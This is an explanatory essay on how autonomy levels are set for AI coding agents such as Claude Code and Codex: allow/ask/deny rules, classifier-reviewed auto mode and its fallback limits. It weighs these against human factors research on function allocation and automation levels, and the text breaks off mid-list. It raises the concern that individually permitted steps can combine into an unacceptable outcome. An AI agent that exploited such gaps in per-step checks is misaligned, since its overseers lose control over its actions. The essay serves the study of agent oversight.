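# Whether setting autonomy levels per task holds up when AI agents chain many actions

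## What is set when an agent's autonomy is set task by task?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, running it and reading the result. Coding agents are a common kind: when a programmer asks for a bug fix, the agent searches the project's files, edits some of them and runs commands on the programmer's machine with the programmer's privileges. Some commands delete files or send data elsewhere, so the makers of these products supply rules for what the agent may do alone, what it must ask about first and what it may not do at all. Each rule sets an autonomy level, which is how far a system may act without a person's involvement.

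Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have dealt with a similar choice since the 1950s. They use the term "function allocation" for deciding which parts of a job people do and which parts machines do. A function's "level of automation" is how much of it the machine does, on a scale from manual to fully automatic. These terms are easier to apply to AI agents than the human factors idea of a task, because one task in a human factors study may correspond to hundreds of the actions for which a coding agent needs permission.

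### The agent loop and the permission rule

Anthropic documents the loop for its coding agent, Claude Code. The model receives the user's request together with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request for one operation, such as reading a file or running a command. Software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model responds again with the longer conversation as its input. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call.

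A step is one action by the agent, usually one tool call. A trajectory is the ordered record of the steps and their results in one task. The agent determines the steps as it works. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model decides what each step requires based on what the previous step returned, and it may chain dozens of actions this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents damage and leak files, reports that a session can run to hundreds of iterations.

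The model can only produce text and tool calls. The software around it, called the harness, runs those calls and enforces the permissions. A prompt instruction such as "do not push to the server" therefore affects what the model attempts but does not change its permissions.

Per-step permission is a rule or approval that decides on one step at a time. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, a rule can give three answers:

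- **Allow:** the harness runs the call without approval.
- **Ask:** the harness stops and waits for confirmation.
- **Deny:** the harness refuses the call.

The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A deny rule for every command that begins with `aws` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls` even if an allow rule names that exact command. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the type of tool and the permission mode, a general setting for the session.

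The harness checks a rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) against the text of the command. If the agent joins two commands into one call, such as `git status && npm test`, the harness splits the call and checks each part separately, so a permission can cover even less than one step. Some read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, need no rule and normally run without a permission prompt.

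A denial does not usually end the agent's work. The harness returns a rejection message as the result of the step, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Much the same happens when a person declines a request and types a reason, and the agent's turn stops only if the person declines without giving one.

### A short coding session

Anthropic illustrates the loop with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", which the agent completes in five tool calls. The tests are small programs that check whether the code in the file `auth.ts` behaves as intended, and the command `npm test` runs them. The table combines this example with the permission settings for two user-selectable modes from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

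| Step | Tool call and result | Manual mode | Accept-edits mode |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 1 | Run `npm test`; three tests fail | Stops for approval | Stops for approval |
| 2 | Read `auth.ts` | Runs | Runs |
| 3 | Read `auth.test.ts`, the file with the tests | Runs | Runs |
| 4 | Edit `auth.ts` | Stops for approval | Runs |
| 5 | Run `npm test` again; all three tests pass | Stops, unless the user saved a rule at step 1 | Stops, unless the user saved a rule at step 1 |

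In Manual mode the programmer answers three prompts, or two after saving a rule for the test command. In auto mode the programmer normally answers none, because a second model, called a classifier, reviews most actions in the background instead and blocks the calls it rates as risky.

Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six harnesses. An edit to a file inside the project, like step 4, needed approval in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot, but not in Codex CLI, OpenCode or Cursor. The same step in the same task can therefore have a different autonomy level solely because of the choice of product.

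### Four units to which a level can attach

The approval prompt at step 1 gives the programmer four answers, which differ in how much they cover: "Yes", "No", a "Yes" that also stops future prompts for `npm test`, and a "Yes" that also switches the session to auto mode.

A plain "Yes" to a permission prompt applies to a single step. The answer that stops future prompts applies to a type of action. For example, Claude Code saves an allow rule for commands that begin with `npm test`, and the rule holds in every later session in the same repository. The equivalent approval for file edits expires when the session ends. Switching to auto mode changes the level for everything the agent does in the rest of the session, and a programmer who only wanted to get past one test command can make that switch with one keystroke.

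Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has settings for the whole agent. OpenAI separates what the agent can do, which depends on a restricted environment called a sandbox, from when it must ask for approval. The approval policies are `untrusted`, under which the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set; `on-request`, under which it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox; and `never`. An agent on `never` in a tight sandbox has a short reach but still has a high autonomy level, because that level concerns a person's involvement and reach does not.

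None of the four answers in the Claude Code prompt refers to the task, the fourth unit. A user who wants to set a level for all of "run the test suite" has to combine smaller settings. In Anthropic's example for unattended use, the user starts the agent with that request, pre-approves only file reading and `npm test`, and selects a mode that blocks everything else. Plan mode is closer to a decision about a task. The agent explores the project and proposes a plan, and the harness blocks edits to the source files until the user approves it.

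"Per task" in human factors and "per step" in agent products are therefore different units. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) deals with underwater search, object recovery and manipulation by remotely controlled machines. Recovering an object is one task, though it takes many separate movements of a mechanical arm. In the coding session, "fix the failing tests" corresponds to recovering the object, and a single `npm test` corresponds to one movement of the arm.

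The timing also differs. Designers usually allocate the known, recurring duties of a cockpit or control room before anyone operates the system. A programmer at an approval prompt decides during the work whether to allow a step that nobody had listed beforehand.

An autonomy level set for one unit of work, such as a step, does not determine the level for another, such as the whole task. In Manual mode, a person must approve every edit and most commands, but the model still chooses which steps to propose, in what order, and when the job is finished, without a prompt for approval. A team can also let every step run and inspect only the finished change before it goes into use. That agent has almost complete autonomy over its steps but needs approval for the task. An argument against dividing a job into tasks may also apply to dividing a task into steps, but someone has to show that it does.

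### The ten-level scale and the four stages

Sheridan and Verplank's report is also the origin of the best-known scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, abridged it to ten short entries. In paraphrase, from least to most automatic:

1. The machine gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
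2. The machine offers a full set of options.
3. The machine narrows the options to a few.
4. The machine suggests one option.
5. The machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The machine gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The machine acts, then always informs the person.
8. The machine acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The machine acts, and informs the person only if its own program so decides.
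10. The machine decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

An approval prompt is at level 5. The model selects one action, and the harness shows it to the user and runs it only if the user approves. An allow rule moves the step to about level 7, since the harness runs the call and then shows the user the result. A deny rule is harder to place. It resembles level 1 because the user must perform the action or leave it undone, but the agent can still recommend the action, which is level 4.

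Nothing in the session exactly matches level 6. A Claude Code user can press Escape to stop a running call, but the harness does not delay an allowed call for a fixed time to let the user object. The scale also assumes that a person approves actions. Codex can send eligible approval prompts to a reviewer agent, in which case the harness still requests approval, but no person gives the approval that level 5 requires.

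The ten entries mostly describe choosing an action and carrying it out. Parasuraman and colleagues extended this to four classes of function, often called stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and implementing it. Each stage can have its own level, so a system might gather data automatically and leave the decision entirely to a person. Human factors researchers have objected to such scales, and to dividing work task by task at all, but the stages help show where an approval prompt comes in the process.

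If the `auth.ts` session is treated as a single task, running the tests and reading the two files is information acquisition, working out why the tests fail is analysis, choosing a correction is the decision, and writing it into the file is implementation. In manual mode, the prompt for the edit comes between decision and implementation. The analysis triggers no prompt because the model does it without a tool call, which leaves the permission rules nothing to match. A programmer who approves the edit therefore also accepts the model's diagnosis, even though no rule required anyone to examine it.

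The same session divides differently when taken step by step, because every tool call involves its own small decision and implementation, even when its purpose is to learn something. Within the task, running `npm test` is a way to gather information, but the harness treats it as executing a program, which is why it needs approval when reading a file does not.

Permission rules apply to each call separately, but some settings depend on what happened earlier in the session. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the harness falls back to manual approvals after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. Only blocked actions count, so a hundred allowed actions leave the count at zero, whatever their combined effect.

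Even in the five-step session, one step changes what another does. Steps 1 and 5 run the same command, `npm test`, and a rule saved at step 1 covers both. At step 4, however, the agent rewrote code that the tests run. The programmer who approved the command at the start therefore approved something whose effects the agent could later change through an edit, and the edit may have been permitted too. Here the result is a repaired program. Over dozens or hundreds of steps, with access to private files, networks and other people's systems, the same arrangement raises the question of whether the outcome is acceptable just because the rules permit every step.

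## Why did human factors researchers object to dividing work task by task?

Dividing work task by task dates from 1951, when ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University planned a research programme for American air traffic control. To predict what pilots and controllers would do in future systems, they asked what people and machines each do better. They published a list of eleven comparisons in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). The list became the usual starting point for function allocation, the division of work between people and machines, and the usual target for critics of that approach.

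### The Fitts list

| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
| :--- | :--- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
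| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Researchers later nicknamed it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, it means designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and colleagues cited a test in which disoriented pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft after seeing their instruments again. An autopilot would respond much faster, so under this rule it should level the aircraft, and the pilot should keep the work that calls for judgement.

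Fitts and colleagues also had reservations. They wrote that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build, and they listed training, keeping up skills and equipment maintenance as other considerations. They also thought people were poor at monitoring automatic equipment, and proposed that machines monitor people instead, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. In 1962 Fitts wrote that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list".

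### Are people and machines comparable?

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan asked why a decade of work since the Fitts report had produced no adequate method for dividing functions between people and machines. He argued that the two are complementary, not comparable. To compare them on a function, a designer has to describe it in terms that fit both, which in practice means engineering terms such as speed, force and error rate. But if engineers can describe a function that exactly, they can generally build a machine to perform it, and the machine will eventually perform it better than a person. The comparison therefore tends to remove people from the system, along with any contributions the description left out.

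In air traffic control, a designer can specify the spacing of landing aircraft in minutes and miles, but nobody can specify that way how a controller should handle an emergency unlike any earlier one. A comparison based on those units therefore omits that part of the controller's work. Jordan accepted that the entries in the Fitts list were correct but objected to using comparison as a way to design.

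Defenders of the list reply that its human column consists largely of abilities that nobody in 1951 could describe mechanically, such as induction and judgement. Fitts had noticed the same paradox, and he concluded in 1962 that engineers' failure to build a machine that matches a person at some function only shows how little psychologists understand the function. The defence is fair to the 1951 report, but it weakens as machines improve. For example, machine learning has given computers a form of inductive reasoning, which removes one entry from the human column. A designer who allocates work by comparing people with machines has to redo the allocation each time this happens, and the person's share keeps shrinking, as Jordan expected.

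### A systematic procedure

In the early 1980s, Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, described an attempt to supply the missing method. Their company, BioTechnology, had reviewed the histories of recent military systems for the US Department of Defense. The department's regulations required designers to allocate functions, but the company could not find one case in which designers had done so systematically for a whole system. It then developed a procedure for the control rooms of nuclear power plants:

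1. Automate every function that must be automatic, for instance because a regulation requires it, because people could not survive in the environment or because they could not react fast enough.
2. Give people every function that must be human, such as developing strategies, detecting trends or judging what an event means.
3. Classify the remaining functions by the kind of performance they need, and allocate each one to the better choice, subject to cost and technical feasibility.
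4. Check the human functions against known human capacities, the system's constraints and the reliability requirements.
5. Ask whether the resulting job would be acceptable to an operator. It should be coherent, for example, and operators should feel supported and important.
6. Pass the design to the engineers, or return to an earlier step.

The design team goes through steps 1 and 2 for the whole system, then each subsystem, then parts of subsystems. According to Price and Pulliam, earlier procedures stopped at an untested proposal, and the tests in steps 4 and 5 were new. Step 5 also requires the team to look at the operator's job as a whole, which the Fitts list does not.

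Decisions made with the procedure still depended on the team's judgement, and Price and Pulliam acknowledged that most existing methods helped with physical skills but not with the mental work that dominates a control room. Jamieson and Skraaning, two later critics of levels of automation, quote Price's 1985 verdict that allocation methods had a "general weakness of applicability". The methods needed large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to the conditions of each new design, and those data did not exist.

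Price and Pulliam nonetheless agreed with Jordan on the main point, concluding that designers should treat people and machines as "complementary components" and not as competitors. They still disagreed with him about whether designers can create a complementary system by assigning functions one at a time, even if they test and revise their choices.

### Automating one part changes the rest

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that this approach cannot work because giving one function to a machine changes the functions left with people. They held that automation transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. If they are right, a designer who divides work this way has compared people and machines on a job that will no longer exist once the machine is installed. Critics use the term "substitution myth" for the mistaken assumption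 that the remaining functions will stay the same.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, gave the example of a household robot that may do many things on its own. Its owner now has to set its goals, monitor its progress and correct it, none of which was part of the housework before. They also reproduced a table comparing the promised benefits of automation with what happened in practice. Automation was supposed to free people's attention, but it gave them more to keep track of. It was also supposed to reduce the knowledge they needed, but they needed new knowledge instead, and they sometimes lacked the context to make a decision because the machine had left them out of the earlier work. Even where automation makes a task more efficient, people may not have less work, because organisations tend to use the gain to demand more output or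 a faster pace.

The list's defenders say the critics misjudge its purpose. They treat the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers automate, not as instructions for designers. It does fairly well as a theory, since designers mostly give routine work to machines and leave diagnosis and planning to people. The defenders also find the critics' alternative too vague. Dekker and Woods proposed replacing "who does what" with the question of how to make people and machines "get along together", but an engineer cannot use the answer to decide whether to automate a particular function.

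Designers have continued to use allocation. A 1997 review found that the Fitts list and its variants were still the most widely used technique. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) keeps allocation but changes its form. It cites a 2019 review that describes allocation as a search through alternatives with different benefits and drawbacks, and it calls for methods that address cooperation and ethics as well as "who does what".

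The continued use of such lists shows that designers need some way to decide what to automate, but not that they can safely decide one function at a time. Although automation changes the remaining work, a team can still allocate functions provisionally, examine the resulting job and revise, as Price and Pulliam proposed. The substitution argument counts most heavily against designers who consider the work finished once they have assigned every function to a person or machine.

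### The operator who has to take over

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already analysed one way automation changes the remaining work. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it fails, call a more experienced colleague or take over. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and mental skill to diagnose the fault. People keep these skills by using them, but automation removes most chances to do so, which leaves the operator poorly prepared to take over when the process is hardest to control.

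Bainbridge illustrated the loss of manual skill with operators who change the output level of an industrial process. An experienced operator makes as few adjustments as possible and brings the output to its new level quickly and smoothly. With an inexperienced operator, the output swings above and below the target. A skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching an automatic controller may come to perform like the inexperienced one.

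Operators need their skill even while the machine is working properly, because monitoring it also takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains, in its account of Bainbridge's paper, that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

Fitts and colleagues had raised much of this in 1951. They warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot could lose skill in manual control. They also wrote that a controller could not make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and just before it. They saw railways as a better model, since people kept the trains moving while mainly automatic equipment guarded against collisions.

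The list's defenders therefore find it ironic that critics use Bainbridge's points against the Fitts report. This is a reasonable defence of the report, but it does not help a designer who uses only the list, because none of the eleven entries covers what happens to a person's skill after a machine takes over the work.

Bainbridge's argument assumes that someone must eventually step in. An operator's loss of manual skill matters less if the plant can shut itself down safely without help. Experiments are also needed to measure how much skill operators lose. Fitts and colleagues presented their view of human monitoring partly as a hypothesis and suggested testing it in power plants and military lookout posts.

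### What does a level describe?

Levels of automation allow finer choices than the Fitts list, because a machine can do part of a function while a person approves or vetoes the result. But some critics argue that people apply the scale to the wrong unit of work. In 2018 Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich wrote that the abridged ten-level scale deals with "a momentary action or decision", whereas each level in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 original modelled a whole flow of work.

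Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, had earlier described what the abridgement left out. The original three-page table had one column for the person's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows showing how they depended on each other. In an example adapted from the table, the person asks for options and the computer finds them. The person then asks the computer to select an action, approves the selection, and may ask for a report after the computer has acted. The abridgement mostly describes the computer's side of this exchange.

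According to the 2011 paper, Sheridan and Verplank's title for the table included the words "for a single elemental decisive step", which qualifies the 2018 criticism. Each level did describe a flow of work between a person and a computer, but only for one decision. The original scale was therefore no more suited than the short one to grading a long job. Later researchers applied it to all kinds of activity in complex systems, and Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels.

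A machine's autonomy depends on how someone defines its task. Johnson and colleagues used the Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles, as an example. A car that completed the course was fully autonomous at that task but might have been far from autonomous at going to the shop for groceries. Some of the unsuccessful cars could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Such a car is semi-autonomous at driving a course with traffic but fully autonomous at following an empty road. Almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task, so a level means little unless the designer also states the task and the situation.

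The order of the levels is also open to question. A computer that offers a set of options ranks below one that selects an action. But if the first computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what was available, that computer may have more influence over the outcome than its low rank suggests.

Parasuraman and colleagues had dealt with part of this in 2000 by giving separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They said their model does not prescribe what to automate, and proposed that designers judge each candidate design by its effects on human performance. Johnson and colleagues agreed that such measures are useful but asked what the levels add to them besides labels. In their view, the designer still has to build one version, try it, build another and compare the results.

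The argument continued in a 2018 special issue of a human factors journal. The opening paper, by David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, noted several objections to levels of automation. One, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, was that the levels do not identify who is responsible for a system's outcomes. In the same issue, Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, defended the levels as a key aspect of the design of autonomous systems.

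Her position is compatible with much of the criticism. Designers still have to decide whether a machine will wait for approval before it acts, and a level is a short way to record that decision. Researchers comparing two versions of the same function also need a way to describe the difference. A level can serve both purposes even if people can't use it to choose a version or predict how the function will affect the rest of the work.

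### Changing conditions and simultaneous work

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, went further in 2012 and recommended that the department abandon the debate over how to define levels of autonomy. Its task force of retired senior officers, technologists and academics had heard from several organisations about how levels could guide new designs. Bradshaw and colleagues report that the members unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems.

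The board reasoned that a mission's functions change as it goes on and that many of them run at the same time. Each function can have its own division of work between person and computer, so one level cannot describe the whole vehicle. A surveillance drone might hold its course automatically while an operator chooses where to search and software marks images for an analyst to judge. If the drone were simply called "level 5," no one could tell which of these activities needs a person's approval.

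Bradshaw and colleagues added that a machine's capabilities are relative to the conditions it was designed for. A home thermostat works well unsupervised indoors, but it was not designed to be an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. More complex software can also work well alone under familiar conditions and fail badly when they change. A level of autonomy that was suitable when designers chose it may therefore become unsuitable even if the machine stays the same.

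Levels can also make simultaneous work look sequential. At level 6, the computer gives the person time to veto an action. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that the person must then watch and assess the computer while it works. The original description required the computer to inform the person early enough to stop it, yet the table listed no function for stopping.

The board's criticism was narrower than its recommendation might suggest. It objected mainly to using the scale as a roadmap, in which each level is a harder stage of development than the last, and it said that people who used the scale this way had often misinterpreted Sheridan. In its own account, the board still divides work by function, with a separate division for each function that can change during a mission. Researchers had already developed methods like this under names such as "adaptive function allocation" and "adjustable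 autonomy".

Bradshaw and colleagues doubted that more flexible allocation would be enough, because people and machines perform many functions together. They gave the example of analysts who work with software agents to understand events on a computer network as they happen. The analysts and the software depend on each other continuously, so there may be no clear moment when one hands the task to the other. This objection to allocation is stronger than any in the board's reasoning, but it applies only to work shared this closely.

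### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues proposed an alternative they called coactive design. The designer begins with interdependence, meaning what the people and machines in an activity need from each other. In the 2011 example, a person who has to approve an action needs to know what the computer proposes, its reasons and how confident it is. The computer needs the person's approval and any limits on what it may do before it can start. Other help, such as a progress report or a warning that conditions have changed, is useful but not essential.

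Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed this into a design method with three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of what it knows about the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability:** each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to plan around them.
- **Directability:** each party can influence what the other does.

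A robot crossing rubble shows how observability, predictability and directability work together. If the designer leaves the choice of footsteps to the robot, one bad foothold may cause a fall, but if the operator chooses them, he or she has to place dozens by hand. Under coactive design, the robot plans the footsteps and displays them on a three-dimensional image of the ground before it moves, which makes the plan observable. It then follows that plan, so the operator can predict where each foot will land. The operator can also direct the robot by moving one footstep off a loose stone and leaving the others alone.

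On the ten-level scale, this robot is at level 5 because it suggests a plan and waits for approval. A robot that displayed only "Path ready. Proceed?" would also be at level 5, even though its operator could not notice the loose stone or correct the plan.

Johnson and colleagues' analysis can also help a designer judge a proposed change. Suppose a computer used to present options and wait for a request before selecting one, and a new version selects an action immediately. The new version is more autonomous on the scale, but the analysis shows that the person can no longer see the options or decide when the computer should choose among them. The designer can then consider whether the extra speed is worth that loss.

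Coactive design does not fully answer the defenders of function allocation. Sheridan remarked in 2004 that nobody had yet defined human-machine cooperation in useful terms. Other defenders complain that theories about complementarity are hard to test because they make few definite predictions. The 2014 method gives designers a more concrete procedure, but they still have to decide how much the machine will do. They also have to break the activity into functions before they can list what each party needs from the other, which is the same kind of advance analysis that the Fitts list requires.

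## What have experiments and simulations found about such divisions?

Parasuraman and Matthew Johnson both thought designers should judge a division of work by how people perform under it, but they differed on how much designers can learn in advance from an autonomy level. For levels to guide design, raising one should affect people in roughly the same way across systems. Researchers have tested this in experiments, and others have used simulations to study whether a person who can handle each assigned function can also handle all of them together.

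### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, and three colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two versions of a system that differed in their "degree of automation". A version had a higher degree if it automated a stage of the work more fully or automated a later stage as well. For example, software that diagnoses a patient and recommends a treatment has a higher degree than software that only diagnoses, and a system that also gives the drug automatically through a pump has a higher degree still.

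The team ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation, and then by each result, such as the operators' speed or accuracy. Versions shared a rank if the original experimenters had found no statistically significant difference between them. The team then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if the rankings have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the averages across experiments.

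| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |

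Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what will happen next. More automation went with better performance and less work while the automation functioned, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after a breakdown. The team called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The benefit during normal operation is the best supported of these results. In the nine experiments that included a breakdown, performance was worse at higher degrees of automation in five, had essentially no relation to the degree of automation in three and was better in one. Situation awareness declined in five experiments, stayed the same in four and improved in two. The team tested only for effects in the predicted direction, and the p-values for situation awareness (0.049) and workload (0.056) fell on either side of the usual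 0.05 threshold.

The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The average tau was +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The team attributed this to people understanding a situation better when they choose the actions themselves. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a person might have to take over. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general boundary.

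An AI agent that proposes a command and waits for approval is beyond that boundary, because the model has chosen the action before the person sees it. None of the 18 experiments involved such an agent, and none compared short chains of actions with long ones. They show that people's response to a breakdown can depend on how much the machine was doing beforehand, but not whether a series of individually acceptable actions has an acceptable result.

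Less work also leaves people free to do other things, which may partly explain why they lose track of the situation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that situation awareness fell below that of manual driving when drivers did something unrelated to driving, both in highly automated cars and with adaptive cruise control, which regulates only speed and distance. Drivers using cruise control still have to watch the road, whereas drivers of highly automated cars can look away. Results for levels of automation between these two are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found about the same workload as in manual driving, and that some found many more glances away from the road. The effect of an automation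 level thus seems to depend partly on what people do with the attention it frees.

### Do professional operators show the same trade-off?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning's paper in the 2018 special issue, looked separately at the four experiments with other participants. More automation improved the routine performance of airline pilots in a full flight simulator. More automation made no difference to air traffic controllers on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis. One group of military personnel performed the same at every level, and another performed worse with more automation. Situation awareness did not change in any of the three experiments that measured it.

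These four experiments give little support to the trade-off, but they are weak evidence against it. Only the experiment with controllers included a breakdown, and only the controllers and pilots were doing work close to their own jobs. The ranking method treats every non-significant difference as a tie, so an experiment too small to detect an effect counts as one that found none.

Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full control-room simulator. Software guided the crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. More automation did not change the crews' task performance or workload, but it improved their situation awareness, the reverse of the lumberjack effect. The effect size (partial eta-squared) was 0.30, meaning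 that the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in situation awareness scores once other factors in the analysis were set aside. They concluded in their full 2019 report that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

In 2018 they had accepted that levels might predict performance in simple work. For complex work, they pointed to practitioners who had tried levels and given them up. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration described several airlines that had started with rigid levels of cockpit automation. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer in many different combinations, which cannot be ranked in a single order. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. In 2014 a speaker at a workshop on automated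 oil drilling asked whether anyone there found levels useful, and nobody said yes. These cases concern how easy levels are to apply and are not evidence about whether more automation makes people worse at taking over.

Kaber, whose paper opened the special issue, accepted that the predictions had been unreliable and wanted more detailed models. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help if the concepts themselves were faulty. Wickens, a co-author of the meta-analysis, defended the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of it could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

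In their 2020 reply to the plant experiment, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that it had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant did not close, but the software that helped the crew kept working. Software that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve, and more automation might improve it further. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to make the software itself stop working or suggest a wrong step.

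They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had asked the operators how important various readings were, but not what the readings were at that moment. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators had also rated how "out of the loop" they felt, meaning out of touch with what the system was doing, and these ratings did follow the lumberjack pattern. In the reply, they argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

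The remaining objections were that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference in performance, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during the failure. The small sample could explain why the experiment found no decline in performance, but it is a poor explanation for the improvement in situation awareness, which was large enough to detect even with few crews. Whether that improvement is real depends on how well the experiment measured situation awareness.

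The objection about the valve is a good one, but it narrows the lumberjack effect to a claim about what happens when the automation fails. A plant designer also needs to know how well a crew with working automation deals with a fault elsewhere. Wickens and colleagues agreed that the meta-analysis had lacked professionals in realistic settings, and they regarded its application to complex work as an open question. That question has practical importance for the nuclear industry. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by staff of the US nuclear regulator, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues expect new reactor designs to be highly automated and to change what operators do.

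A chain of actions can also lead to a bad result without either kind of failure, when the machine carries out every step as its designers intended and no part of the plant is faulty. The operator then has no breakdown to respond to. These experiments did not test this important case, because they varied only how much of the work the machine did, not how the steps combined.

### Each function and the whole set

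In *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett examined how task assignments work in combination. They used "agent" for any member of a team, human or machine, and distinguished taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is what the job itself requires, such as controlling an aircraft's speed. Teamwork is the work created by dividing the job among agents, such as telling the autopilot which speed to hold and checking that it does so. Each way of dividing the same taskwork creates different teamwork. A pilot who controls the speed by hand, for example, does not have to instruct or check the autopilot.

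Feigh and Pritchett reviewed earlier research and derived five requirements for any division of work. One is that each agent must be capable of each function it receives, taken individually, which is the requirement the Fitts list deals with. Another is that each agent must be capable of its whole set of functions, including the teamwork, under realistic conditions. A division that meets the requirement for individual functions can still fail the one for the whole set.

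Suppose an air traffic controller gives a flight crew a new route shortly before landing. The crew must answer the controller, find the new charts and reprogram the flight computer all at once. None of these tasks is difficult alone for a trained pilot, but together they create a short peak in workload. A designer who looked only at the average workload might miss such peaks, because automation often lowers the average without removing them.

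A person's total workload is also not simply the sum of the workloads of each function. If two functions depend on the same information, taking one away saves little effort because the person still has to gather that information for the other. A function that needs its own information can add more work than it appears to. Feigh and Pritchett therefore recommended coherent roles, in which a person's functions draw on shared knowledge and serve a recognisable goal.

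Functions assigned separately can also interfere with each other through the physical system. For example, a pilot may control the angle of the aircraft's nose while an automatic throttle controls the engines. A change in thrust also affects the nose angle, so the pilot has to correct for what the throttle does. Feigh and Pritchett concluded that many important properties of a division show up only in detailed simulation or actual operation.

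These requirements are design criteria, not experimental findings. They also concern ability, whereas a permission rule concerns what an agent is allowed to do. They do establish that sound individual assignments don't guarantee that the whole division is sound.

### A simulated descent into Los Angeles

Feigh and Pritchett had both worked on a NASA-funded project at the Georgia Institute of Technology that put divisions of cockpit work through such a simulation. Eric Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, the final report on the project, described a computer model of a Boeing 747-400 descending from 31,000 feet towards a runway in Los Angeles. (He is not the Johnson of coactive design.) The pilot was also a computer model. The team compared four ways of dividing the work:

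- **Highly automated:** instructions from air traffic control go straight into the flight computer, which manages the route and the descent. The pilot monitors it. No airline used this arrangement at the time.
- **Mostly automated:** the pilot receives the instructions and enters them, and the computer does the rest.
- **Mixed:** the computer manages the horizontal route, and the pilot sets the targets for altitude and speed.
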